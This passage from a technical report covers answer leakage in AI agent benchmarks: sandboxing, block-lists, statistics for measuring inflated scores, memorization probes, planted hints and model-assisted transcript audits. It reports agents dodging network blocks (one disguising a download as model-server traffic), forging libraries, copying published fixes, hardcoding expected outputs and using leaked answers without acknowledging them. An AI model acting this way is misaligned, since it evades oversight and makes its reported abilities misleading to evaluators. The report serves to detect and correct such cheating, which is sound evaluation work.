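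| Private or new tasks | Pages that discuss the test | Copies that appear once the tasks circulate | None during the run |

For most repair tasks, closing the network is the best choice. In the setup that Dan and colleagues use, the container can reach only the server that runs the model. They also turn off web tools that run outside the container. This step is easy to forget, but an agent program may send its searches through the model company's servers, where a firewall around the container can't block them. The restrictions also have to withstand deliberate attempts to get around them. In one run, Gemini disguised a request for a software package as traffic to the model's server, and the harness blocked it.

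Blocking network access is fair only if the image contains everything a correct solution needs. Otherwise, the agent may fail because a library is missing, or it may forge the library, as some agents did in these runs. Telling the agent that it has no network access keeps it from wasting time on downloads.

An allow-list lets the agent download libraries, but the evaluator has to check what else the listed sites hold. The safest way to allow a package registry is to provide a local copy with nothing newer than the base commit. A list that protects one test can also fail to protect another. Wang and colleagues found that the research agent Valyu Deep Research, which seems to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, never opened a page with the answer in 100 MedQA questions. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from papers in PubMed, its leak rate was 78%.

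Block-lists suit tests that need the open web, but they are always incomplete. Anthropic's block-list for HLE has 27 patterns, and the harness rejects any address that contains one. Some patterns cover whole sites, including Hugging Face and several homework-help services. Others cover a single blog post, forum thread or research paper, which suggests that people added them as they found each leak. The list applies to the search tool as well as the tool that opens pages, because the preview in a search result can itself show the answer.

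In addition to using the list, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read every HLE transcript and flag possible leaks. Staff reviewed the flagged transcripts, and confirmed cases counted as wrong. An improved version of this check later found three cases that the first version had missed, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

Two other common protections can also be bypassed. HLE and GPQA require users to request access on Hugging Face, but people with access have uploaded open copies. Both datasets also contain a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the test and exclude it from training data. Han and colleagues found copies with the string removed.

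A frozen set of web pages gives every agent the same material and lets others repeat the test later. Its quality depends on when the pages were saved and how they are searched. *Bench to the Future*, a forecasting benchmark from FutureSearch, returns only pages saved before the outcome was known. But as El Lahib and colleagues point out, it ranks them with live Google search, so hindsight can still affect the order. Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking by simple word counts or with an older language model. Either method would remove most of the hindsight, though the agent might find fewer useful pages.

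New tasks avoid the problem for a while, because no one has yet published their answers as part of a test. According to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, the web search test *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) uses only facts from the previous 90 days. Models without web access answer fewer than 2% of its questions correctly, and models with web access score 25 to 40 points lower on it than on BrowseComp. People find the two tests about equally hard, so The Decoder attributes the drop to the loss of memorized answers. Some of the drop could come from the absence of leaked answers online, and the comparison can't separate the two causes.

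Private tasks last longer, and with them agents can use the web and the repository's history as they would at work, which is why Jain favours CursorBench. But outsiders can't inspect the questions or repeat the test, and CursorBench's owner also sells one of the models.

In forecasting, the evaluator can ask about events that haven't happened yet, as *ForecastBench* does, so that no search can retrieve the outcome. A search can still find other people's forecasts, because sites such as Metaculus publish them while a question is open. Using them is legitimate when the goal is the best prediction, but a model that copies the crowd's probability can't show that it forecasts as well as people do. To compare the model with people, the evaluator should block the forecasting sites and leave the rest of the web open.

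## Measuring how much a leak is worth

A model's score may be nearly right even if the model could look up the answers, because it may have rarely used the leak or been able to solve most of the tasks without it. An evaluator therefore can't judge how far to distrust the score just from knowing that the leak existed.

### A simple formula for inflation

Suppose a model uses a leak on a share *u* of the tasks. It solves a share *c* of those tasks and a share *p* of the others. Then

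observed score = (1 − *u*)*p* + *uc*

Suppose a model looks up the answer on 20 of a benchmark's 100 tasks (*u* = 0.20). It solves 19 of those 20 (*c* = 0.95), since a copied fix occasionally fails, and 48 of the other 80 (*p* = 0.60), so it scores 67%. If it would have solved 60% of the looked-up tasks by itself, its score without the leak would have been 60%. The leak therefore added *u*(*c* − *p*), which is 7 points.

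This estimate assumes that the looked-up tasks are no harder than the rest, which is wrong if the agent searches for the fix only when it gets stuck. If *q* is the share of the looked-up tasks that the model would have solved without the leak, the true inflation is *u*(*c* − *q*).

| Looked-up tasks the model could have solved by itself | *q* | Score without the leak | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
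| 18 of 20 | 0.90 | 66% | 1 point |
| 12 of 20 | 0.60 | 60% | 7 points |
| 2 of 20 | 0.10 | 50% | 17 points |

All three rows have the same observed results. Transcripts of the standard run can show *u*, *c* and *p*, but not *q*, because nobody saw the model attempt those tasks without the leak.

*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of cheating by coding models, gives some reason to expect a low *q*. It includes ambiguous problems for which the harness accepts only one arbitrary output. A model is unlikely to pass these without hardcoding the expected output or changing the tests, and models cheated on them much more often than on the other problems. If agents use leaks in the same way, they will use them most often on problems they would otherwise fail.

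### Copied answers that the model didn't need

Other evidence suggests that agents look up many fixes they could have written themselves. Of the 351 tasks on which Dan and colleagues caught a model copying from GitHub, the model still solved 237 with GitHub blocked. An evaluator who marked every copied answer wrong would have removed about three times as many solved tasks as blocking GitHub did.

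Jain's audit of Claude Opus 4.8 supports the same conclusion. The agent retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs. Counting those runs as failures would cut its score from 87.1% to about 32%, but in the strict run its score fell only 14.1 points, to 73.0%. If the agent still passed the tasks it had originally solved without retrieving the fix, it must also have solved roughly three-quarters of the tasks where it had retrieved it.

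With the same figures, the simple formula can go badly wrong. The two most common kinds of lookup appeared in 57% and 9% of all runs. If no run contained both, the agent looked up 66% of the tasks and solved about 95% of the rest, so the formula would put its honest score at 95%, higher than its score with the leak. If every run with the less common kind also contained the more common one, the estimate would be 75%. The 95% estimate makes sense only if the agent looked up the harder tasks, and the gap between the two estimates is a good reason to run the evaluation again with the leak closed.

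### Comparing the two runs task by task

The evaluator should keep the result of every task in both runs, not just the totals. Suppose that, out of 731 tasks, a model fails 30 in the strict run that it solved in the other run, and solves 10 that it had failed. Its score falls by 20 tasks, or 2.7 points. If a model solves about 60% of tasks, its scores on two unrelated samples of this size could easily differ by that much. But here both runs use the same tasks, so only the 40 whose results changed can show an effect.

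McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses just those tasks. If the strict conditions made no difference, each changed task would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. With *L* losses and *G* gains, the test statistic is

χ² = (*L* − *G*)² / (*L* + *G*)

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. For 30 losses and 10 gains, the statistic is 10, and a value at least that large would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time.

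Zheng, Shang and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison for *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, their repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro. Dan and colleagues report the result for one model.

| | Passed with leaks blocked | Failed with leaks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Passed before | No change | 186 |
| Failed before | 15 | No change |

The statistic is 171² / 201, or about 145. The exact form of the test computes the probability that 201 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 186 to 15. That probability is about 1 in 10³⁸, so chance can't explain the difference.

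Calculating the size of the drop requires the total number of tasks, although the test does not. If the comparison covered all 731 public tasks, the net loss of 171 is 23.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20 to 27. The net loss is a better estimate than the 186 losses alone, because some of those results would have changed in any second run.

Many task results can change without any leak. In their comparison of agent programs, Dan and colleagues ran GLM-5.3 on the same 642 tasks with two different programs, keeping the network closed both times. The model solved 15 tasks only with the first program and 21 only with the second. Although 36 results changed, the scores differ by less than one point, and the exact test gives a probability of 0.41. Across all nine combinations of model and program, the task, model and program together explained only about 35% of the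 variation between passes and failures. An evaluator who reported only the 15 losses could make an ordinary rerun look like evidence of a leak.

Jain gives total scores for the standard and strict runs but not how many tasks changed from pass to fail or from fail to pass, so readers can't apply the test. This hardly matters for a fall of 14.1 points, but it does for falls of one or two. Publishing whether each task passed or failed in both runs would fix this. If the budget allows, the evaluator should also repeat each run several times and compare each task's success rate.

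### What else a strict run changes

The paired test shows that results differed between the two sets of conditions, but not that the leak caused the difference. An agent with no network also loses access to documentation and libraries, which can make it fail tasks it would otherwise pass.

What is blocked therefore affects how well the comparison measures a leak. Zheng and colleagues blocked a list of sites, including code-hosting sites, so most documentation should have remained available. Dan and colleagues use a complete block, which also removes documentation, so a fall in score is harder to attribute to the leak.

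The task text must also stay the same across the comparison. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* both blocks leaks and refines 102 tasks. Clearer instructions could turn failures into passes, so comparing scores from the old and new wording could hide part of the inflation caused by leaks.

An evaluator can estimate how much losing the documentation lowers the score by running a second set of tasks, whose fixes have never been public, with the network open and then closed. If the score falls by 14 points on the public tasks and by 3 on the private ones, the leak accounts for about 11 of the 14 points, provided that agents need outside documentation equally often for both sets. An easier solution is to put a copy of the documentation in the container for both runs.

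The measured value of a leak applies only to the setup that produced it. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Jain measured score drops of 3.8 to 9.1 points for Claude Opus 4.8 at different effort settings. The drop was larger at low effort than at medium or high, so even the direction in which effort changes the drop is hard to predict.

### Asking for a file without showing the code

A strict run can't stop a model from remembering the answer. To check for memorized answers, researchers use partial-input probes, which leave out so much of the task that a model should not be able to solve it. If the model solves it anyway, that suggests the missing information came from somewhere else.

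Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave models the text of an issue and the name of the project, but no code or list of files. Each model had to name one file that the developers' fix changed. The table shows the results for OpenAI's o3, the best of the ten models on SWE-bench Verified. The last column leaves out issues that mention a file path or contain an import statement.

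| Source of the issues | All issues | Issues without such clues |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 69% | 63% |
| Newer issues from the same projects | 59% | 50% |
| Other popular Python projects | 55% | 47% |

(These figures come from the paper's charts. Its text puts the best result on the other projects at 53%, though the chart also shows 56% for Claude 4 Opus.)

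Liang and colleagues take the fall from the first row to the third as a sign that models remember particular benchmark tasks, and the low result in the last row as a sign that they know the benchmark's projects unusually well. Both explanations are plausible but uncertain. Human reviewers chose the issues in SWE-bench Verified partly for their clarity, and a clear issue makes the right file easier to guess. Projects also differ in how predictably they name their files.

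*Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) reports a two-part probe of Claude models that helps separate these explanations. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet named at least one correct file, with and without the list of file paths.

| Benchmark | Issue only | Issue and file list |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 72.8% | 83.6% |
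| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 34.9% | 87.2% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 34.0% | 74.0% |
| BeetleBox | 43.0% | 68.6% |

With the list of file paths, the model did slightly better on the January tasks than on SWE-bench Verified, so the January issues were clear enough to work with. Without the list, it did less than half as well on the January tasks. It apparently already knew the file paths in SWE-bench's projects and needed the list for the other projects.

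That is good evidence of memory, but not necessarily of the fixes, since a developer who had worked on Django for years could also name the right file. The researchers emphasize a wider gap, between the 65% of SWE-bench Verified issues and the 12.2% of BeetleBox issues for which the model named every changed file. That measure also depends on how many files each fix changes, so a benchmark whose fixes change more files would look less memorized.

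Knowing the correct file may not help an agent much, because it can search the repository. In Al Awad and Ivanov's experiment, supplying the correct file names raised the success rate by only 7.7 points.

Remembering the patch itself would matter more, and Liang and colleagues tried to test for that. They deleted the functions that each fix changes and asked models to write them again from the issue and the rest of the file. On SWE-bench Verified, 34.9% of the five-token runs in Claude 4 Opus's code matched the developers' version (tokens are words or pieces of words), compared with 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects. But a fix often leaves most of a function unchanged, so the model may have been recalling the old code, which is available to it in a normal run anyway.

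In another test, the models saw only the code before each changed passage and had to continue it. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of the tasks. This percentage is not the share of fixes that the model had memorized, because some changes are short enough for a good programmer to predict, and Liang and colleagues report no result on other benchmarks for comparison.

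### Showing the options without the question

Multiple-choice tests allow a similar probe, in which the model is given the options but not the question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tried this with 12 models and 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. All the models scored well above chance. GPT-5 picked the correct option for 55.7% of the questions from ARC, a school science benchmark on which random guessing would get about a quarter right.

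Some of this success comes from badly written options. In one question, the options for what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat) were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model incorrectly chose the glass bottle.

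But the models more often used knowledge that the test was meant to measure. The researchers classified 180 written explanations of the models' choices on ARC. In many of them, the model recalled relevant facts, ruled out options that were false in themselves, or worked out what the question probably was. The inferred question had the same meaning as the real one 83% of the time when the model chose correctly, and 9% of the time when it chose wrongly. None of the inferred questions matched the original word for word, which is some evidence against memorization, although a model could remember a question loosely.

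A high score from a model that hasn't seen the question is a reason to read the answer options. It doesn't prove that the benchmark is broken, or show that the model ignores the question when it has one.

Options can still raise scores when the question is present. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks and found that large models tended to score significantly higher when they could reason after seeing the options than when they had to answer freely. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave 12 models 2,576 medical exam questions with and without the options. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% with the options to 50.9% without them, and the drop was significant for every model under McNemar's test.

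That 31-point drop doesn't measure leakage, because everyone who takes the exam sees the options, and a question such as "Which of the following is false?" has no definite answer without them. The drop does show that an exam score is a poor guide to how well a model would answer a doctor's open question.

Nananukul and Kejriwal tested for memorization by asking models to reconstruct a hidden question from its answer options. The best model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, reconstructed 26.8% of the questions, and the weakest reconstructed 9.3%. Averaged over the 12 models, accuracy in the ordinary multiple-choice test was 7.4 percentage points higher on the questions a model could reconstruct than on those it could not.

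By the formula for inflation, familiarity adds roughly two points to the score if *u* is 0.268 and *c* − *p* is 7.4 points. This estimate may be too high, because easy questions are easier both to answer and to reconstruct, or too low, because a model may have seen questions it cannot reconstruct. But the result makes it unlikely that memorized questions account for most of these scores. For every model, the largest group of questions was those it answered correctly but could not reconstruct.

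### Measuring what a hint adds

Probes and strict runs describe whole benchmarks. For a single hint, the evaluator can measure how much it raises the probability of the correct answer. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, provide a measure called pointwise V-information, where V stands for the family of models under study. For an input *x* and a correct answer *y*, it is

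PVI(*x* → *y*) = log₂ *g*′[*x*](*y*) − log₂ *g*[∅](*y*)

Here *g*′ is a model trained with the inputs and *g* is the same kind of model trained without them. Each term uses the probability its model gives to the correct answer, and the result is in bits.

For a hint, the comparison should start from what the model can already do with the question:

value of hint = log₂ P(answer | question, hint) − log₂ P(answer | question)

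If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 10% without a hint and 80% with it, the hint is worth log₂ 8, or 3 bits. On a four-option question, a hint that lets a guesser rule out two wrong options is worth 1 bit, and one that states the answer is worth 2 bits. A misleading hint has a negative value.

How much of a leak is usable depends on the model. An encrypted answer key contains all the answers, but it doesn't help a model that can't decrypt it. The evaluator therefore has to measure a hint's value on the model under test, or on one with similar knowledge. The text-only probes that Hou and colleagues used on generated hints were too small to meet that condition.

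Training two models for each check takes a lot of compute. *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (2023) adapts the measure to models that learn from examples in the prompt.

Researchers have also used this measure to judge written explanations, but leaks inflate the scores. In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) scored explanations for true-or-false questions by how much they helped a model predict the answer. Relevant facts written by people scored 0.121, while a bare statement of the answer scored 0.673. To correct this, Jiang and colleagues trained the scoring model to ignore words that give the answer away. The facts then scored 0.115 and the bare statement 0.038.

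The 0.673 is an error when the goal is to judge explanations, but it is what the measure should detect when the goal is to audit hints. Comparing the two versions is useful because a hint whose value nearly disappears after the correction was probably giving the answer away rather than helping the model reason.

Bits don't convert directly into points on a benchmark. A hint that raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.8% is worth 3 bits but adds less than one point. In a repair task, many programs can fix the same bug, so the evaluator can't look up the probability of a single correct answer. Instead, the evaluator can run the model many times with and without the hint and compare the success rates.

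### Planting hints on purpose

Researchers can also leak an answer on purpose and see what the model does with it. In *Unspoken Hints*, Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025) took 100 problems from each of four sets, three of maths problems and one of logic puzzles, and added the answer after each problem. One version closely imitated a real accident by labelling the answer "restricted data" and including a note that asked a research assistant to remove the line before prompting the model. Another model judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint.

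| Problems | Model | Accuracy without hint | Accuracy with leaked answer | Responses that acknowledged the leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (maths contest) | GPT-4o | 17.5% | 70.8% | 3.1% |
| AIME (maths contest) | Gemini 2 Flash | 68.5% | 92.5% | 5.7% |
| GSM-Hard (school maths) | GPT-4o | 67.7% | 77.0% | 1.0% |
| GSM-Hard (school maths) | Gemini 2 Flash | 68.0% | 87.1% | 1.1% |
| MATH-500 (advanced maths) | GPT-4o | 78.6% | 90.8% | 0.0% |
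| MATH-500 (advanced maths) | Gemini 2 Flash | 92.5% | 100.0% | 2.2% |
| UniADILR (logic) | GPT-4o | 34.4% | 69.0% | 1.0% |
| UniADILR (logic) | Gemini 2 Flash | 41.3% | 87.0% | 2.2% |

The leak usually helped most where the model had been weakest, as the formula predicts. But GPT-4o still failed 29% of the contest problems when given the answer, so evaluators should measure *c* rather than assume it is 100%.

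Gemini's gain on the contest problems is misleading because the percentages cover only responses in the required format. Without the leak, Gemini produced 73 such responses, of which 50 were correct. With the leak, it produced 53, of which 49 were correct.

The last column also needs careful reading, because a model that solved a problem by itself had nothing to acknowledge. But GPT-4o's accuracy on the contest problems rose by 53 points, so about half of its answers must have depended on the leak, and it acknowledged the leak in only 3% of them. When the hint was an arithmetic expression that the model had to evaluate, Gemini mentioned it in more than three-quarters of its responses on each of the three maths sets, while GPT-4o mentioned it in 7% to 39%.

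It is easier to tell that a model has used a hint when the hint is wrong. If the model switches from its earlier answer to the planted wrong one, the hint is the likely cause. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models this way on 498 multiple-choice questions. Averaged over six kinds of hint, MiniMax-M2.5 switched to the planted answer least often, in 20.2% of runs, and Qwen3.5-27B most often, in 44.6%. Young had Claude Sonnet 4 read the reasoning in the cases where a written hint had changed the answer.

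| What the hint claimed about the wrong option | Answers changed | Reasoning that acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen it in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed it was right | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata listed it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected it | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| It came from unauthorized access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

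Few of these changes are likely to be accidental. The sixth hint, which only moved the planted option to the top of the list without adding text, changed 186 of nearly 6,000 answers.

The models Young tested acknowledged hints far more often than those in *Unspoken Hints*, at rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Young used different models and counted only answers that the hint had changed. The wording of the hints may also matter. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, while an earlier study with less explicit hints found 39%.

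The choice of judge also affected the results. Claude Sonnet 4 gave an overall rate of 69.7%. A second method, which searched for key phrases and sent only unclear cases to a panel of three models, gave 82.6%. For the professor's opinion, the rates were 53.9% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 97.3% with the second method. The phrase search counted any mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the answer depended on the hint.

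Models also acknowledged the hint mostly in their reasoning rather than in their final answers. By a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93% and zero, so an evaluator who stored only the final answers would have seen no sign that this model had used a hint.

Planted wrong answers can help estimate *u* in a real evaluation without relying on the model's own reports. The evaluator puts a false answer where a suspected leak would be, such as in a configuration file, and counts how often the model gives that answer. The count will be too low if the model checks what it finds, because a capable model may reject a false answer but would have accepted the true one.

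## Auditing transcripts and correcting published scores

Planting a false answer requires a new run. If the runs are already complete, the evaluator has to look for leaks in the transcripts and then decide what to do about the scores.

### What counts as obtaining the answer

*Background*, part of Hamin and Edelman's CAISI write-up, judges cheating by what the evaluator intended to measure. It doesn't matter whether the model broke a stated rule or knew that a shortcut was unwelcome, because the score misleads readers either way. Auditors looking for answer leakage can therefore ignore motives and check whether, before it finished, the model received information that was meant to be withheld and that gave away the answer.

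Labeling each transcript yes or no loses too much detail, because an agent can search for the fix without finding it, open the fix without using it, or submit it. Failed attempts were much more common than successes in CAISI's transcripts. On Cybench, for example, CAISI found that every model tried to guess the secret string in at least one task, and none guessed correctly. Those attempts are worth recording, but they didn't raise any scores.

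Some cases are hard to label:

- **Reading project history.** Commits from before the base commit are legitimate if the information boundary allows them, so the auditor has to check which commits the agent saw, not just whether it ran a Git command. The later commit that Claude Opus 4 found, which changed related tests but did not contain the fix, is a partial leak and needs its own label.
- **Recalling a fix from training.** To tell this apart from a leak, the auditor can look for the message in which the answer first appears. If that message is a tool's output or part of the prompt, the answer leaked. If it is the model's own writing, the model either remembered the answer or worked it out.
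- **Finding the fix without using it.** An agent may finish its patch, look up the official one and change nothing. The lookup may still have helped by confirming that the agent could stop.

The test for a recalled fix works only if the transcript is complete. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent had to work out from data how several variables influence each other. It wrote down all six correct links without analysing the data and attributed them to "guidelines". The harness had loaded those guidelines into the system prompt, which the transcript did not include. If the agent had not mentioned its source, an auditor might have concluded that it recalled the answer from training. Models often don't acknowledge the hints they use.

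### Screening with a model and checking by hand

Few evaluators can read every transcript, so most use a model to pick out the suspicious ones. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a typical system. Three reviewer models each receive the transcript and a list of known kinds of cheating, with examples of what to flag and what to ignore. For each kind they find, they give a confidence score from 1 to 10, a reason, and the message numbers where it appears. CAISI averages the scores and reports cases that average at least 5.

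It developed the list by starting with reviewers that flagged too much, such as any internet search, then narrowing the rules after reading the flagged cases. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* adds that clearer task instructions also reduced false alarms. One benchmark's old instructions had banned looking up "any additional information" about a vulnerability, although CAISI considered it reasonable to download the program's source code.

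CAISI tells its reviewers whether the agent passed and shows them the intended solution. It added the result because the reviewers struggled to infer it from the transcript. But a reviewer who knows that an agent passed a very hard task may read innocent steps as cheating, so Cursor did not tell its auditor the result. An evaluator can avoid this problem by asking the reviewer only whether the agent obtained the answer, without revealing the result, and matching the reviewer's labels to the results afterwards. The reviewer still needs the intended solution, or it may not recognise the answer on a web page.

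*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026), a guide written with staff from AISI, CAISI and other evaluators, lists common faults in models used to review transcripts. These models sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript, so evaluators should make them cite the passage. They can miss things in the middle of long transcripts, so splitting these up may help. Some also favour output from models like themselves. Evaluators need to repeat their checks when they change the reviewer model, even if the instructions stay the same.

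People should then read the flagged transcripts and a random sample of the unflagged ones, ideally without knowing which is which. For long runs, a tool such as *Transect* (2026) can help by describing the agent's activities and linking to the original messages.

We can estimate the reviewer model's error rate from the hand checks. Suppose the model flags 60 of 1,000 runs, and people confirm leaks in 45 of them. The model's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 75%. They also read a random 200 of the other 940 runs and find two leaks, which suggests the model missed about nine among the 940. Its recall, the share of all leaks that it found, is then about 45 out of 54, or 83%. But two cases are too few for a firm estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the missed leaks runs from two to 30, so recall could be between 60% and 96%.

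Dubois and colleagues call the right sample size an open question. In their example, they checked a refusal scanner on 400 transcripts and reported an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.998. Leaks are usually harder to spot than refusals, so a leak detector may not do as well.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) lists an agent's isolation from the correct answers among the things transcripts can help check. Transcripts can reveal a route to the answers that an agent used, but not one that every agent overlooked, so even a perfect reading can't show that an environment has no leaks.

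### What the audits found

CAISI applied its system to transcripts it had collected for other purposes. For SWE-bench Verified, it had one run per task from each of five models. Only o3 passed tasks by using a newer version of the code, and it did so on two tasks. On Cybench, GPT-5 found the secret string online three times and o3 once. CAISI estimates that at least 0.3% of Cybench transcripts contain a success that used a leaked answer. People confirmed every reported case, but CAISI doesn't estimate how many it missed.

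Reading transcripts one at a time can miss a pattern that only shows up across many of them. Stein, Brown and colleagues, in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, the paper behind the DebugML audit, built a system called Meerkat to search for such patterns. It works in three stages:

1. Software converts each transcript into a list of numbers that represents its content, and groups similar transcripts together.
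2. An agent receives the groups and a plain-language description of the behaviour to look for.
3. The agent inspects suspicious groups, compares transcripts and gives each one a score. It can also report a set of transcripts that count as evidence only when read together.

A remark about following "project guidelines" looks innocent in a single transcript. But in ForgeCode's leading Terminal-Bench 2.0 entry, 110 of the 364 successful transcripts mentioned such guidelines or the file `AGENTS.md`, often on tasks that the same model had failed with another harness. Stein and colleagues confirmed that the file revealed the answer in nine runs across two tasks. In about 900 successful runs from six other entries, they found only one attempt to cheat, which failed.

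The results depended heavily on the model that ran the search. Claude Opus 4.6 found both leaking tasks and raised one false alarm. GPT-5.4 found one of the tasks and raised three false alarms, and GPT-5.4-mini found neither and raised four.

Meerkat's advantage over reading each transcript separately also varied. Stein and colleagues used Qwen3.5 to test both methods on sets of 100 transcripts with known cases of cheating. They measured average precision, which is higher when the true cases rank nearer the top. On transcripts from *ImpossibleBench*, Meerkat scored 0.887 and separate reading scored 0.793. On another collection, TRACE, Meerkat scored 0.481 and separate reading scored 0.521. Grouping is probably most useful when one harness or one flaw affects many runs.

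The researchers also examined 464 successful Cybench runs and found that the agent had cheated in 16 (3.4%), often by downloading a published solution. In another 11 runs, the agent tried to look up a solution, failed, and then solved the task legitimately. Nine other runs were flagged by mistake and corrected by hand, so a quarter of the 36 flags were wrong. The paper reports nearly four times as many cases as earlier audits had found, but that compares 16 cases with CAISI's four. The two audits covered different models and numbers of runs, so the comparison doesn't show that cheating had become four times as common.

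For SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues scan transcripts for specific events, such as a download that returned content or a change to the folders where packages are stored. Identifying these events takes less judgement than identifying "cheating", and a program can do it with little effort. But the events show only that the agent had an opportunity to cheat. Claude Opus 5 downloaded the task's own repository in 25 runs, although it may not have used the fix in all of them.

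Dan and colleagues do not report an error rate for this scan. They do report that their program for classifying how agents spent their time agreed with a human reader on 147 of 150 sampled commands. A leak audit should report the same kind of check.

### Why a close match does not prove copying

An auditor without transcripts can still compare submitted patches with the gold patches. In November 2025, SWE-bench did this for every entry on its Verified and Lite leaderboards. A script removed comments, ignored files that the gold patch doesn't edit, and checked whether each block of changes in the gold patch appeared word for word in the submission.

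On average, 6.7% of the patches in a SWE-bench Verified submission (about 34 of 500) matched. The highest normal rate was 13%. The average was 4% on Lite, a 300-task subset, and about 2.5% on the full benchmark. The SWE-bench team plans to question any submission with a match rate above 20%.

Many of these matches are probably innocent, because a short fix often has one natural form. Once a programmer knows that `$` lets a Django username end in a line break, replacing it with `\Z` is the obvious repair. An exact match on a long patch with unusual names is stronger evidence, but it doesn't show whether the agent looked up the fix or memorized it.

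The comparison also misses a copied fix if the agent renames a variable or edits a neighbouring line. And an agent could copy the fix in one task out of 20 without bringing the whole submission close to 20%.

The one entry that stood out, Honeycomb's, was a false alarm. Its submission had a match rate of 78.7% on SWE-bench Verified, far higher than the share of tasks it had solved. But the file contained 2,236 patches instead of 500, and only 16 of the 500 that counted matched (3.2%). SWE-bench concluded that someone had probably uploaded the wrong file, with gold patches in the part that was never scored. A high match rate is therefore enough reason to ask for the transcripts, but not enough to accuse anyone.

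### Correcting an affected result

Once people have confirmed a leak, the evaluator can count the run as a failure, rerun the task with the leak closed, drop the task, or remove the whole submission. Each choice affects the score differently.

In the earlier example, a model looks up 20 of 100 answers and solves 48 of the other 80 tasks by itself. Counting the 20 as failures gives a score of 48%, and dropping them gives 48 out of 80, or 60%. If the model could have solved only two of the 20 without help, its true score is 50%, so dropping them gives a score 10 points too high. If it could have solved 18, its true score is 66%, and both corrected scores are too low. In the notation of the last section, counting the runs as failures makes the score too low by *uq*, and dropping the tasks makes it wrong by *u*(*p* − *q*).

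A strict run measures *q* directly, so it gives the best estimate of ability. The evaluator should repeat every affected run once, including those that failed. In one Cybench task, GPT-5.4 found a way to break into the program, but the file with the secret string was missing from the container. It submitted a string from a published solution instead, which was wrong for this version. Rerunning only the successes would leave such failures uncorrected, while any leaked successes that the audit missed would still inflate the score.

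An evaluator that drops a task has to drop it for every system so that the scores still cover the same tasks. Removing a whole submission keeps a doubtful score from being published but also discards the submission's valid runs. Removal makes sense when the harness supplied the answers, because the evaluator then has little reason to trust the remaining runs.

Terminal-Bench adopted rules in 2026 that combine several of these measures. Submitters must provide transcripts for all passing runs, which a model reviews. If the agent exploited a loophole, that run scores zero. If the submitter cheated, for example by supplying answers, the maintainers remove the whole submission and decide case by case whether the organisation may submit again. Submitters can challenge a finding.

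Scoring a run as zero is simple and discourages cheating, but it understates what the model could do without the leak. Submitters' right to challenge mainly corrects false alarms, because they have no reason to report a leak that the reviewer missed. The maintainers rely on the community to report cheating. They also plan to publish the reviewing model's code so that submitters can check their runs before submitting them. This should help honest teams find accidental leaks, but a dishonest team could use it to learn what escapes detection.

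ForgeCode's entry shows how much the choice matters. Its 364 passes and 81.8% score are consistent with five runs of each of the 89 tasks.

| Treatment | Passes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 364 of 445 | 81.8% |
| Drop the two tasks with confirmed leaks | 355 of 435 | 81.6% |
| Count the nine confirmed runs as failures | 355 of 445 | 79.8% |
| Replace every run that mentions the file with the same model's result in another harness | – | 71.7% |
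| Count all 110 passes that mention the file or guidelines as failures | 254 of 445 | 57.1% |

The 71.7% comes from Stein and colleagues, and would have moved the entry from first place to fourteenth. It probably underestimates the honest score, because many of the files seemed to contain ordinary advice, such as installation instructions, and a good harness may legitimately help a model. The 79.8% may be too high, because the researchers could not see the complete files and read only some of the suspicious transcripts by hand.

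They also blame ForgeCode's developers for the leak, whereas Terminal-Bench blames the agent. In one task, the file gave the answer the grader expected and cited an earlier run that had scored zero. Whoever wrote the file therefore seems to have had scoring results, but could have been either a person or an agent.

Correcting scores can also raise the rank of systems that never used the leak. After Superconductor corrected its affected runs, Composer 2.5 fell from eighth place to 16th, and GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex harness, which had no affected runs, ended up tied for first.

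### Audit trails and the cost of publishing them

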